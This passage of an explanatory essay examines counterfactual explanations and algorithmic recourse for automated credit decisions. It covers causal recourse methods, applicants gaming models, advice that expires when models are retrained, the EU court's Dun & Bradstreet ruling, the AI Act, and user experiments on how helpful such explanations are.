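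Buijsman instead gets the direction from the order in which a program runs. The lender's program has to calculate h before the score. If an engineer overwrites the score with 30, A's debt remains 12, but if the engineer changes the debt to 10, the score changes.

Buijsman also thinks that mechanistic explanations of models may differ little from explanations of Woodward's kind. If a mechanism in a program is a series of operations that make a difference to the output, then describing the mechanism also describes what depends on what. The first and second lenders show that this holds only when the explanation includes the internal steps.

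The mathematical view also allows explanations that involve neither a mechanism nor a change to an input. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease. A theorem that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 shows that any imperfect test for carriers must have at least one of three faults: its risk estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, its average estimate for healthy people differs between the sexes, or its average estimate for carriers differs between the sexes. A developer who has removed two of these faults but keeps failing to remove the third can learn from the theorem why every attempt has failed and why retraining the model again will not help.

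## What a counterfactual lets an affected person do

A counterfactual can be useful to the person it concerns even if it explains little about the model. After a refusal, A may accept the lender's criteria and want to meet them next time, or may think the decision was wrong and want the lender to reverse it. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help with both, but changing the outcome requires knowing what will happen after A acts, while contesting the decision requires knowing what the lender did.

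### From a changed input to an action

Suppose A takes a second job that pays another £5,000 a year, to reach the income of 45 that would have been enough. The job is across town, so A borrows £1,000 for a car and then applies again.

| | Income | Debt | Excess debt h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first application | 40 | 12 | 4 | 20 | refuse |
| The counterfactual | 45 | 12 | 3 | 30 | approve |
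| A with the second job and the car | 45 | 13 | 4 | 25 | refuse |
| The income A now needs | 47.5 | 13 | 3.5 | 30 | approve |

The counterfactual was true, and A reached the income it specified, but it applied only if A's debt stayed at 12. A clerk who re-enters A's application can change the income without changing the debt, but A can change the income only by taking a second job, which also changes the debt. In Woodward's terms, the clerk's edit is an intervention on income and the second job isn't, because the job also affects the score through A's debt.

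Wachter and colleagues point out that counterfactuals describe only how the model responds, so producing one doesn't require knowing what causes what in the outside world. They also suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career, to keep the result realistic. But that requires knowing how careers affect income and, in A's case, debt.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes building this knowledge into the search. In its example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. However, people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a pay rise also increases their balance.

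The effect of a pay rise can be worked out in three steps:

1. Find what the savings rule leaves unexplained about this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 in the bank came from somewhere else.
2. Change the salary, for example to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

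A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the counterfactual asked for $25,000. Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest action whose full consequences change the decision:

min over actions a: cost(a), provided that the model approves the application that results from a

The ordinary search instead minimises the distance between two applications. The application with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000 is further from the original than the one with a balance of $30,000. But by the paper's measure, it requires about half as much effort from the applicant, because the extra savings come with the salary.

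The advice can also fail because changing one feature may change others. A counterfactual might recommend planting rice at a higher altitude, but if the temperature drops by 1°C with every 100 metres of altitude, the move may not improve the harvest. Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who changes only the features a counterfactual mentions is certain to end up with the application it describes only if those features don't affect any others in the application.

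In a test on German credit data, a model rated a 32-year-old man a risky customer. The ordinary method returned an age of 38. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, the ordinary advice required 39% more change on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These percentages depend on an assumed diagram of what affects what, and on a formula that divides each change by the feature's range and so puts years of waiting on the same scale as dollars. But few people would choose to wait six years rather than wait one year and borrow $800 less.

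A's car is a harder case than the savings because the higher income didn't cause the loan. A pay rise in A's old job would not have required a car. Karimi and colleagues mention actions that change several inputs at once but leave them for later work. To advise A properly, the lender would have to consider particular jobs as well as amounts of income.

### What the lender doesn't know about the applicant's life

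Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a similar problem with a lender that considers income and length of employment. Two applicants learn that a higher income would have been enough, but not that length of employment also matters. One may move to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and the lender refuses again. The other may stay and qualify with a smaller raise than the counterfactual specified, because the extra months in the job also count.

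The assumption that each feature corresponds to an action is one of four that Barocas and colleagues find behind such explanations. Another is that the spread of the training data shows how hard each change is. The distance measure that chose between income and debt for A had this weakness. A third is that the decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life, but someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay just to get a loan.

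The fourth assumption is about the model. Advice to increase a number is safe only if increasing it further never hurts the applicant, but a model might learn to favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five. (A's lender doesn't have this problem, because more income or less debt never lowers the score.) Loans also come at different interest rates. If a lender explains how to qualify for an expensive loan, the applicant may not realise that a cheaper one was possible, and the lender may profit more from the expensive one.

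The lender could tailor its advice by finding out about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues think this would be a disaster for privacy, and note the irony of intruding on people to respect their autonomy. The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes themselves. Companies may refuse to do this for commercial reasons, because enough answers would reveal the model.

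The tool still seems the better solution, because A knows about the car and the lender doesn't. If A could have entered an income of 45 and a debt of 13 before taking the job, A would have foreseen the second refusal.

### Satisfying the model without becoming creditworthy

A could also get approved much more quickly by borrowing £2,000 from a sister and using it to pay off part of the recorded debt. The credit record would show a debt of 10, the score would be 30, and the lender would approve. But A would owe as much as before and be no more likely to repay the loan.

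In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a changed decision "acceptance" and a real change in the outcome the model is meant to predict "improvement". They imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Since the model relies on symptoms, a counterfactual might lead a visitor to take cough drops, which would get them in but leave them just as infectious.

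Karimi and colleagues' method can make the same mistake. It accounts for how the inputs affect one another, but not for how they affect infection or repayment. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the training data, from which a model learns which things occur together but not which cause which. This is compatible with Baron's claim that counterfactuals identify real causes. The recorded debt is a real cause of A's score, but lowering it by borrowing from a sister doesn't make A more likely to repay.

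König and colleagues therefore change the condition that an action has to meet. Their method looks for the cheapest action a for which

P(the person becomes qualified, given their present situation and a) ≥ γ

where γ is a level of confidence chosen in advance. For A's lender, "qualified" would mean able to repay. The method considers only actions that affect the outcome itself, so it might recommend vaccination to the hospital visitor but never cough drops. Its main drawback is that somebody has to know what makes people repay loans, which is much harder to find out than what makes a model approve them.

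König and colleagues don't think it is always wrong to game a model, since some models do morally questionable jobs. For example, if a hiring model marked people down for mentioning a religious charity, an applicant who left the charity out would be gaming the model but hardly doing anything wrong.

### Advice that expires

Applicants often need months to follow advice, and lenders retrain their models in the meantime. The advice itself can change how the new model scores applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Free tools can fake GitHub activity. If the company recommends more activity and many applicants use these tools, activity will stop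 being a sign of skill. The next version of the model will then give it no weight, and the company will reject the people who followed its advice.

König and colleagues tested this on several artificial datasets and on real data about college grades. They had applicants follow the advice, retrained the model on a mixture of old and new data, and counted how many applicants it accepted. With the college data, acceptance dropped by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, and by about as much for those who had followed Karimi and colleagues' method. It did not change for those who had followed the improvement-focused method. The drop was this large partly because König and colleagues deliberately made the features that are only signs of ability easier to change. But such features often are easier to change, as with GitHub activity, which can be faked.

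Advice can stop getting people accepted even if following it makes them more likely to be qualified. In another of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The company accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree. It refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified, and advises them to get a degree. Only 18% of those who get one become qualified.

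Suppose the company then retrains its model on 100 records, 80 from the original applicants and 20 from people who took the advice. Forty of the first group and all 20 of the second have a degree. About 26 of these 60 people are qualified, which is 43%, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people the old model would have accepted. This could not have happened if at least half of those who took the advice had become qualified. A company therefore also protects its other applicants when it recommends only actions that are likely to succeed.

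Competition is another reason advice stops working. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers cases where places are limited. If A's lender could afford only a hundred loans a month and many refused applicants raised their scores to 30, the threshold would rise and some of them would be refused again. The program trained in the paper gives advice that should still work after a set period, taking into account how the advice itself changes the competition.

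In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have the lender build its model by predicting how applicants will respond to its advice, retraining on the data that would result, and repeating both steps until the model stops changing. They prove that this process converges for simple linear models if applicants' reactions are not too strong. On credit data, accounting for cause and effect gave people less reason to manipulate features that have no effect on repayment. Like the other causal methods, this one requires the lender to know the causal relations first.

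Barocas and colleagues report a legal solution proposed by Wachter and colleagues. The law could treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the changes it had described, even if its model had since changed. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object that if the changes don't make people more creditworthy, this promise commits the lender to decisions it knows are wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for the lender to recommend only changes that help people repay, and to say how long the offer lasts. A could then take the second job knowing what the lender would require and by when.

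### Recommendation or explanation

The advice now depends on A's car, what makes people repay, other applicants and next year's threshold, none of which explains why the lender refused A. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) conclude in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse is a recommendation problem, not an explanation problem.

They argue that explanation and advice can exist without each other. A counterfactual about age, like the one for Baron's applicant Sara, explains something about a decision but gives no advice. A recommendation to reduce a debt may work even if the lender refused mainly because of a feature the person can't change, but it would then hide the real reason.

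If recourse is a recommendation, designers can learn from research on systems that recommend films or products by modelling what each user wants. They also need a standard for judging what to recommend. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien take theirs from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which considers what people have a real opportunity to do or be, not just what they are formally free to do. For example, two applicants may have the same income and debt, but one who looks after a parent may find it much harder to take a second job. The best recommendation for that applicant may be far from the nearest counterfactual.

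The argument successfully separates the two purposes, although a recommendation can still explain something if it gives the expected result of the action. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) is more critical of recourse, arguing that the trend towards feasible, actionable explanations has ethical downsides and that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

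Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an account of the decision itself. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the agency claimed its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not told the customer enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to disclose.

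In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism" behind an automated decision, and of its result (paragraph 57). This right is meant to let them give their point of view and contest the decision.

Paragraph 59 rules out the most obvious ways to provide a mechanistic explanation, even though the Court starts with what sounds like a right to one. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 62, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual.

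This is a limited endorsement. The word "could" leaves the decision to the Austrian court, and the judgment also requires the agency to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A can't tell from "You would have been approved with a debt of 10" that the lender also looked at income. Telling people how far changes in their data would have mattered also seems to require more than the single nearest change. An explanation of how A's score varies with both income and debt would fit the judgment better.

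### What the person still cannot check

The Austrian case also shows why a plausible statement may not be enough. The agency had given the customer a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. But the refusal was based on a different assessment, that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. A counterfactual calculated from the score would have been about the wrong assessment, and she would have had no way to tell. A is in the same position, because a clerk can run the model and check in a minute whether a debt of 10 would have been enough, but A can't.

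An expert appointed by the Austrian court said the customer would need information including her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt these requirements as the standard for an explanation, but it said that if the two results really differed, the agency would have to explain why.

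A counterfactual can reveal an error in the data, but only if it happens to involve the figure that is wrong. Suppose the lender's record counts a £2,000 debt twice, so it shows that A owes £12,000 instead of £10,000. If the lender says that a debt of £10,000 would have been enough, A will notice the mistake. If the lender says instead that an income of £45,000 rather than £40,000 would have been enough, A may find a second job without learning of the mistake. The GDPR gives people a separate right to see their data, and anyone who thinks a decision is wrong should probably use that right first.

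People also can't tell from a counterfactual whether the lender used something it shouldn't have, which was the problem for Baron's applicant Alex. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might go into the Austrian score. A counterfactual that didn't mention sex would not have told the customer whether hers had counted.

The judgment partly addresses this by involving a third party. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A customer might therefore get a short statement about how her data mattered while a judge examines the formula. The idea that counterfactuals suit people who can't use a mechanistic explanation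 is more convincing under this arrangement, because they don't have to take the statement on trust.

### The EU's AI Act and American credit notices

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Goethals and colleagues quote, also covers decisions an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The system's role could matter a great deal to A. If a loan officer made the final decision, A would want to know whether the officer considered anything besides the score.

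Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's association. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026.

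It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the amendment by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that its starting date has not moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

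American lenders were explaining refusals long before anyone proposed counterfactuals for machine learning. As Barocas and colleagues described the law in 2019, a lender that rejected an applicant had to send an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons, in practice no more than four. A sample form included reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender had to give its actual reasons but did not have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. For example, it could list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

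Official guidance suggested two ways to choose the reasons. A lender could pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who had only just passed. Neither method searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. An applicant who falls far short on one factor and narrowly short on another would probably be told about the larger shortfall in an adverse-action notice and the smaller one in a counterfactual.

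The notice is therefore less useful to someone who wants to reapply, since it may not state how much has to change, or even in which direction. But it is more useful to someone who wants to object, because it is supposed to include whatever counted most, even things the applicant can't change. Barocas and colleagues worry that a counterfactual could persuade people that their own choices led to a decision that really depended on race. One of the American laws that require the notices also prohibits discrimination in lending, so a lender that told applicants only the easiest change to make could leave out the information the law was meant to reveal.

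## What experiments with users show

Psychologists can test whether counterfactuals lead people to false beliefs and whether they help in other ways. Their experiments measure whether people are satisfied with an explanation, can better predict what the system will do, make better decisions, and rely on the system only when it is right. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, applicant A may be pleased to learn that a debt of 10 would have been enough, but still be wrong about what the lender will do with applicant B's application.

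Researchers often skip tests with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the property that the proposed method was supposed to improve.

### Predicting who is over the limit

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online to try SafeLimit, a simulated phone app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It applies a standard formula to five facts: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the person's stomach is full. Participants first judged 40 drinkers and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual with each answer, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the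 limit because he drank 4 units, and a third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions, both rounds | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust in the app | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

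The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw only results, but the difference was less than two drinkers in 40. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group. The differences in satisfaction and trust were much larger. The counterfactual group scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the causal group on satisfaction and about 0.9 higher on trust. People were no more satisfied with a causal explanation than with none.

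The small gain in accuracy may have little to do with counterfactuals as such. The causal explanation repeated a figure already on the screen, while the counterfactual added a new one by showing the app's output for a second, slightly different drinker. The counterfactual group therefore saw twice as many cases as the others.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the two kinds of explanation more closely. Their counterfactuals gave no new figures, only that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. The causal explanation was that she was under the limit because she drank few units. They also made an unfamiliar version of the task by keeping the numbers and renaming everything else, so that the app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle.

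In the first of their four experiments, 177 people read explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new ones. The counterfactuals contained no extra figures, but people still rated them as more helpful. They predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. On average, their predictions were correct for 66% of the drinkers and 56% of the chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

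Warren and colleagues also found that people learned some features much more easily than others. Between the first 40 drinkers and the second 40, participants got better at judging cases that depended on sex or a full stomach. They did not get better at cases that depended on units, weight or time, whichever explanation they had read. This is a problem for A, because income and debt are both amounts. Methods for computing counterfactuals mostly don't account for how easily people learn different features.

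### Rules, examples and a disputed result

Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains only if it suggests a correct generalisation. If so, people in experiments should do better with a rule than with separate cases. One of the two pieces of support Buijsman finds for this is a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. According to a summary in *Evaluating XAI* by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), rules helped people understand a system, and rules about why it did something helped more than rules about why it did not do something else. Since a counterfactual is closer to a "why not" explanation, this result doesn't favour counterfactuals.

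The other is van der Waa and colleagues' own work. In their first experiment, 45 people without diabetes imagined having the disease and being advised by a system to take more or less insulin than usual. After 18 practice situations, they predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and said which of three listed factors had decided it. During the practice, one group read what van der Waa and colleagues call rules, another read examples, and a third read no explanations.

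People given rules were clearly better at naming the deciding factor. People given examples did no better than people given no explanation, who were already right nearly 70% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the system's advice. People given rules also rated their own understanding of the system higher than people given no explanation did. Across all participants, those who thought they understood the system well did not score noticeably higher on either test.

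Buijsman reports these results correctly, including the failure to improve prediction, but they are weak evidence that rules are better than counterfactuals. A typical "rule" was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had planned to drink one unit of alcohol or less. Buijsman acknowledges that this is itself a counterfactual. It is like telling A that the lender would have approved any debt up to 10. The "examples" were two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had. Readers had to work out the threshold for themselves.

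The experiment therefore mostly compared a counterfactual that states a threshold with a pair of cases, one on each side of it. Stating the threshold helped people see which factor mattered. No participant received a rule as general as the lender's full formula, so the experiment did not test whether a broad rule would have improved prediction. Van der Waa and colleagues think the explanations failed because each covered a single decision and gave no underlying reason. Many participants said the explanations were hard to apply to new situations.

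Later papers have made the disagreement look larger than it is. Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals did not help people predict what a system will do, but Celar and Byrne list their work among studies suggesting that counterfactuals do help.

Warren and colleagues found a small gain over no explanation, while van der Waa and colleagues found none. Sample size could account for the difference. Warren and colleagues' counterfactual group was ahead of the group with no explanation by a little over half a standard deviation. The insulin experiment had only 15 people in each group, and an experiment of that size would miss such a gain about two times in three. Its participants also had fewer than half as many practice cases, and the advice was easy to guess without help. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the results of user tests as mixed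 in general and lists other factors that seem to matter more than the counterfactuals themselves, including how familiar people are with the subject, whether they have to predict or diagnose, and whether the features are categories or amounts.

People may need counterfactuals even when they have a good rule. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants who had a system's rules in front of them predicted its recommendations quickly and accurately, but were slower and less accurate at judging whether a particular change to the input would alter the recommendation. A loan officer with the lender's formula could make the same kind of mistake. Giving A the answer for a debt of 10 saves A a difficult calculation.

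### Better decisions or bolder ones

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 other people to imagine that the figures in each new case were their own, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals made decisions that matched the app's more often than people who had read causal explanations did. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are more useful to people for making their own decisions than for predicting someone else's.

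The advantage was small, and it depended on the type of case. Eight of the 16 new cases were safe and eight were unsafe. Each difference below is the midpoint of the range that Celar and Byrne report.

| New cases | Decision that matches the app's | Group that made it more often | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | drive, or handle the chemical | counterfactual | about 15 points |
| Unsafe | don't drive, or don't handle it | causal | about 8 points |

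Over all 16 cases, the counterfactual group's lead was about 3.5 percentage points, or roughly half a case. Celar and Byrne think explanations have more effect when they mention a bad outcome. A counterfactual explanation mentions one when the actual outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if…"), and a causal explanation mentions one when the actual outcome was bad.

Participants judged the new cases without explanations, and each had earlier read only one kind. The counterfactual group chose to drive more often in both safe and unsafe cases, so it may simply have become more willing to drive. If so, counterfactuals led to slightly more correct decisions, but also to more decisions to drive over the limit, which is a much worse mistake than taking an unnecessary taxi.

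Counterfactuals have done better in a game that Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues designed, in which players repeatedly choose which plants to feed the animals in an alien zoo. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), they found that counterfactuals helped players, compared with giving no explanation. The game is a more favourable setting than the drinking app because each counterfactual is about the player's own last choice and the player can use it in the next round.

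*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports a second experiment with the game, comparing the nearest counterfactuals with ones restricted to plausible values. Players given the nearest ones performed better but were no better at saying which plants mattered. In both groups, close to 90% agreed that the explanations were understandable and well presented. The result doesn't show that lenders can ignore plausibility, because players don't know what a plausible diet for an alien would be, whereas anyone would notice that advice to raise a grade average to 8.4 is implausible.

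Counterfactuals can also give people wrong ideas about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), 93 people advised an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, and others obviously don't, such as owning an office plant. A few, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely results of a high salary. One group received no information from an AI system. A second learned that the system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

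The group with counterfactuals was more willing than the other two groups to recommend that Tom take these steps to increase his salary. But it was no more likely than the second group to expect people with office plants to earn more. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, but not how well they thought each factor predicted one. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for education or for working in the private or public sector, which people already thought made a difference.

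Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a note. For those with counterfactuals, the note explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. With the note, people's recommendations fell to about the same level as among those who had seen only the prediction. A lender could easily add a similar note to its advice. It might stop A from assuming that all the suggested changes make people more likely to repay, though it would not tell A which ones do.

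### Noticing that the system is wrong

Van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow advice. Another 45 people used a system that gave advice on insulin doses and was right two thirds of the time. During practice, they learned after each decision whether they had been right. The system's mistakes came from wrong thresholds. For instance, it lowered the dose when more than 20 minutes of exercise was planned, but the correct threshold was 17 minutes. People who had learned the correct threshold could therefore catch the mistake if they were shown a rule that stated the system's threshold.

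People followed the advice more often when it was explained with either rules or examples, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. If they had become more willing to follow only the good advice, their decisions should have improved. The evidence that people followed the advice more often is weaker for rules than for examples. The result for rules only just reached statistical significance after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion affected the result.

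In their last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less, for example, put someone over the limit. When people made their own decisions, they agreed with the reversed app in 43% of the drinking cases and 53% of the chemical ones. Counterfactual and causal explanations led to the same level of agreement, and people no longer found counterfactuals significantly more helpful.

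Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than the type of explanation. People rated the reversed explanations as less helpful when they were about alcohol than when they were about chemicals, presumably because they know that drinking less doesn't put anyone over the limit. Someone who knows nothing about chemical safety can't spot the equivalent error. The explanations were useful for detecting errors only to people who could already judge them, which fits the distinction between experts and beginners in Guo and colleagues' framework.

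### Explanations by purpose

People don't always prefer counterfactuals. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animations of 14 driving scenes. In response to different prompts, they explained why a blue car acted as it did to reach its goal, how other things in the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated how satisfying and complete the explanations were, and whether they were detailed enough.

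The raters gave slightly higher marks to explanations by purpose and by influence than to counterfactuals. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, as in "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians". It made no difference whether the writers had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

The results may differ from those of the drinking experiments partly because a car seems to have aims, whereas an app that calculates blood alcohol does not. The prompts may also have put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. Participants were asked to explain the car's actions in the other two cases, but for counterfactuals they were asked only for changes to the scene. Some of the resulting counterfactuals explained little, such as that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians.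 The categories also overlapped, since 73% of the answers contained at least two kinds of explanation.

These ratings measure satisfaction, not what people could do with the explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Celar and Byrne for the claim that counterfactuals help people predict a system better than mechanistic explanations do, but Celar and Byrne found no difference in prediction. Being told the car's purpose could well be useful to a passenger. A passenger who thinks the car stopped to protect pedestrians will expect it to stop at the next crossing too. But if the car stopped only because of a road marking, the same satisfying explanation would lead the passenger to expect too much of it.

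### Explanations written by language models

Explanations from language models can also raise people's confidence without much improving their predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy hardly changed. It fell by 2 percentage points on questions written by GPT-3.5, rose by 1 point on questions written by GPT-4, and rose by 4 points on the type of question where explanations helped most. There were 100 questions of each type, so the largest gain was only four more correct predictions.

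This seems to conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where models' explanations of their own answers did improve predictions. That research used much newer models than GPT-4, and their explanations may have been better. Its predictors were also language models, which may use explanations better than people do. In the GPT-4 experiment, a language model that made the same yes-or-no predictions as the participants agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

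Replacing participants with language models would make user tests much cheaper, but the same figure is a reason for caution. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) explores this substitution using the design of Celar and Byrne's first experiments. Only a test with loan officers, however, can show whether they would find and use the information in an explanation.

### What experiments with novices cannot show

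Several of these experiments compare counterfactuals with "causal" or "mechanistic" explanations, but those explanations describe a system's inputs or surroundings. "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" doesn't describe how the app combines units with weight and time, and "the car was influenced by the pedestrians" doesn't describe the car's software. The results therefore don't show whether a counterfactual is more useful than an account of the system's internal parts. Kieras and Bovair did test such an account, though a fictional one, and it helped most when something had broken, which never happened in the drinking experiments.

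The prediction tasks also suit some users better than others. An auditor needs to know how a model treats many different people, so testing predictions about 40 unseen drinkers is a reasonable way to measure what an auditor would learn. But A wants to reverse a single refusal. To find out whether a counterfactual helps with that, researchers would have to give people counterfactuals about their own applications, give them time to find the money or a second job, and record what happened when they applied again. Warren and colleagues' participants did a 28-minute session for £2.61, which is too short to include a month of saving or a change to the lender's model.

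It is also hard to tell how the results would change with professionals. Doctors have medical knowledge, colleagues to ask and patients who may be harmed, so they might reject a bad explanation more quickly, but they may also have too little time to read it. Van der Waa and colleagues chose people without diabetes because patients' different experiences with insulin would have made the groups harder to compare. But the people who would use the system are patients who have adjusted their own doses for years, and they have the kind of knowledge that helped participants notice the bad explanations about alcohol.
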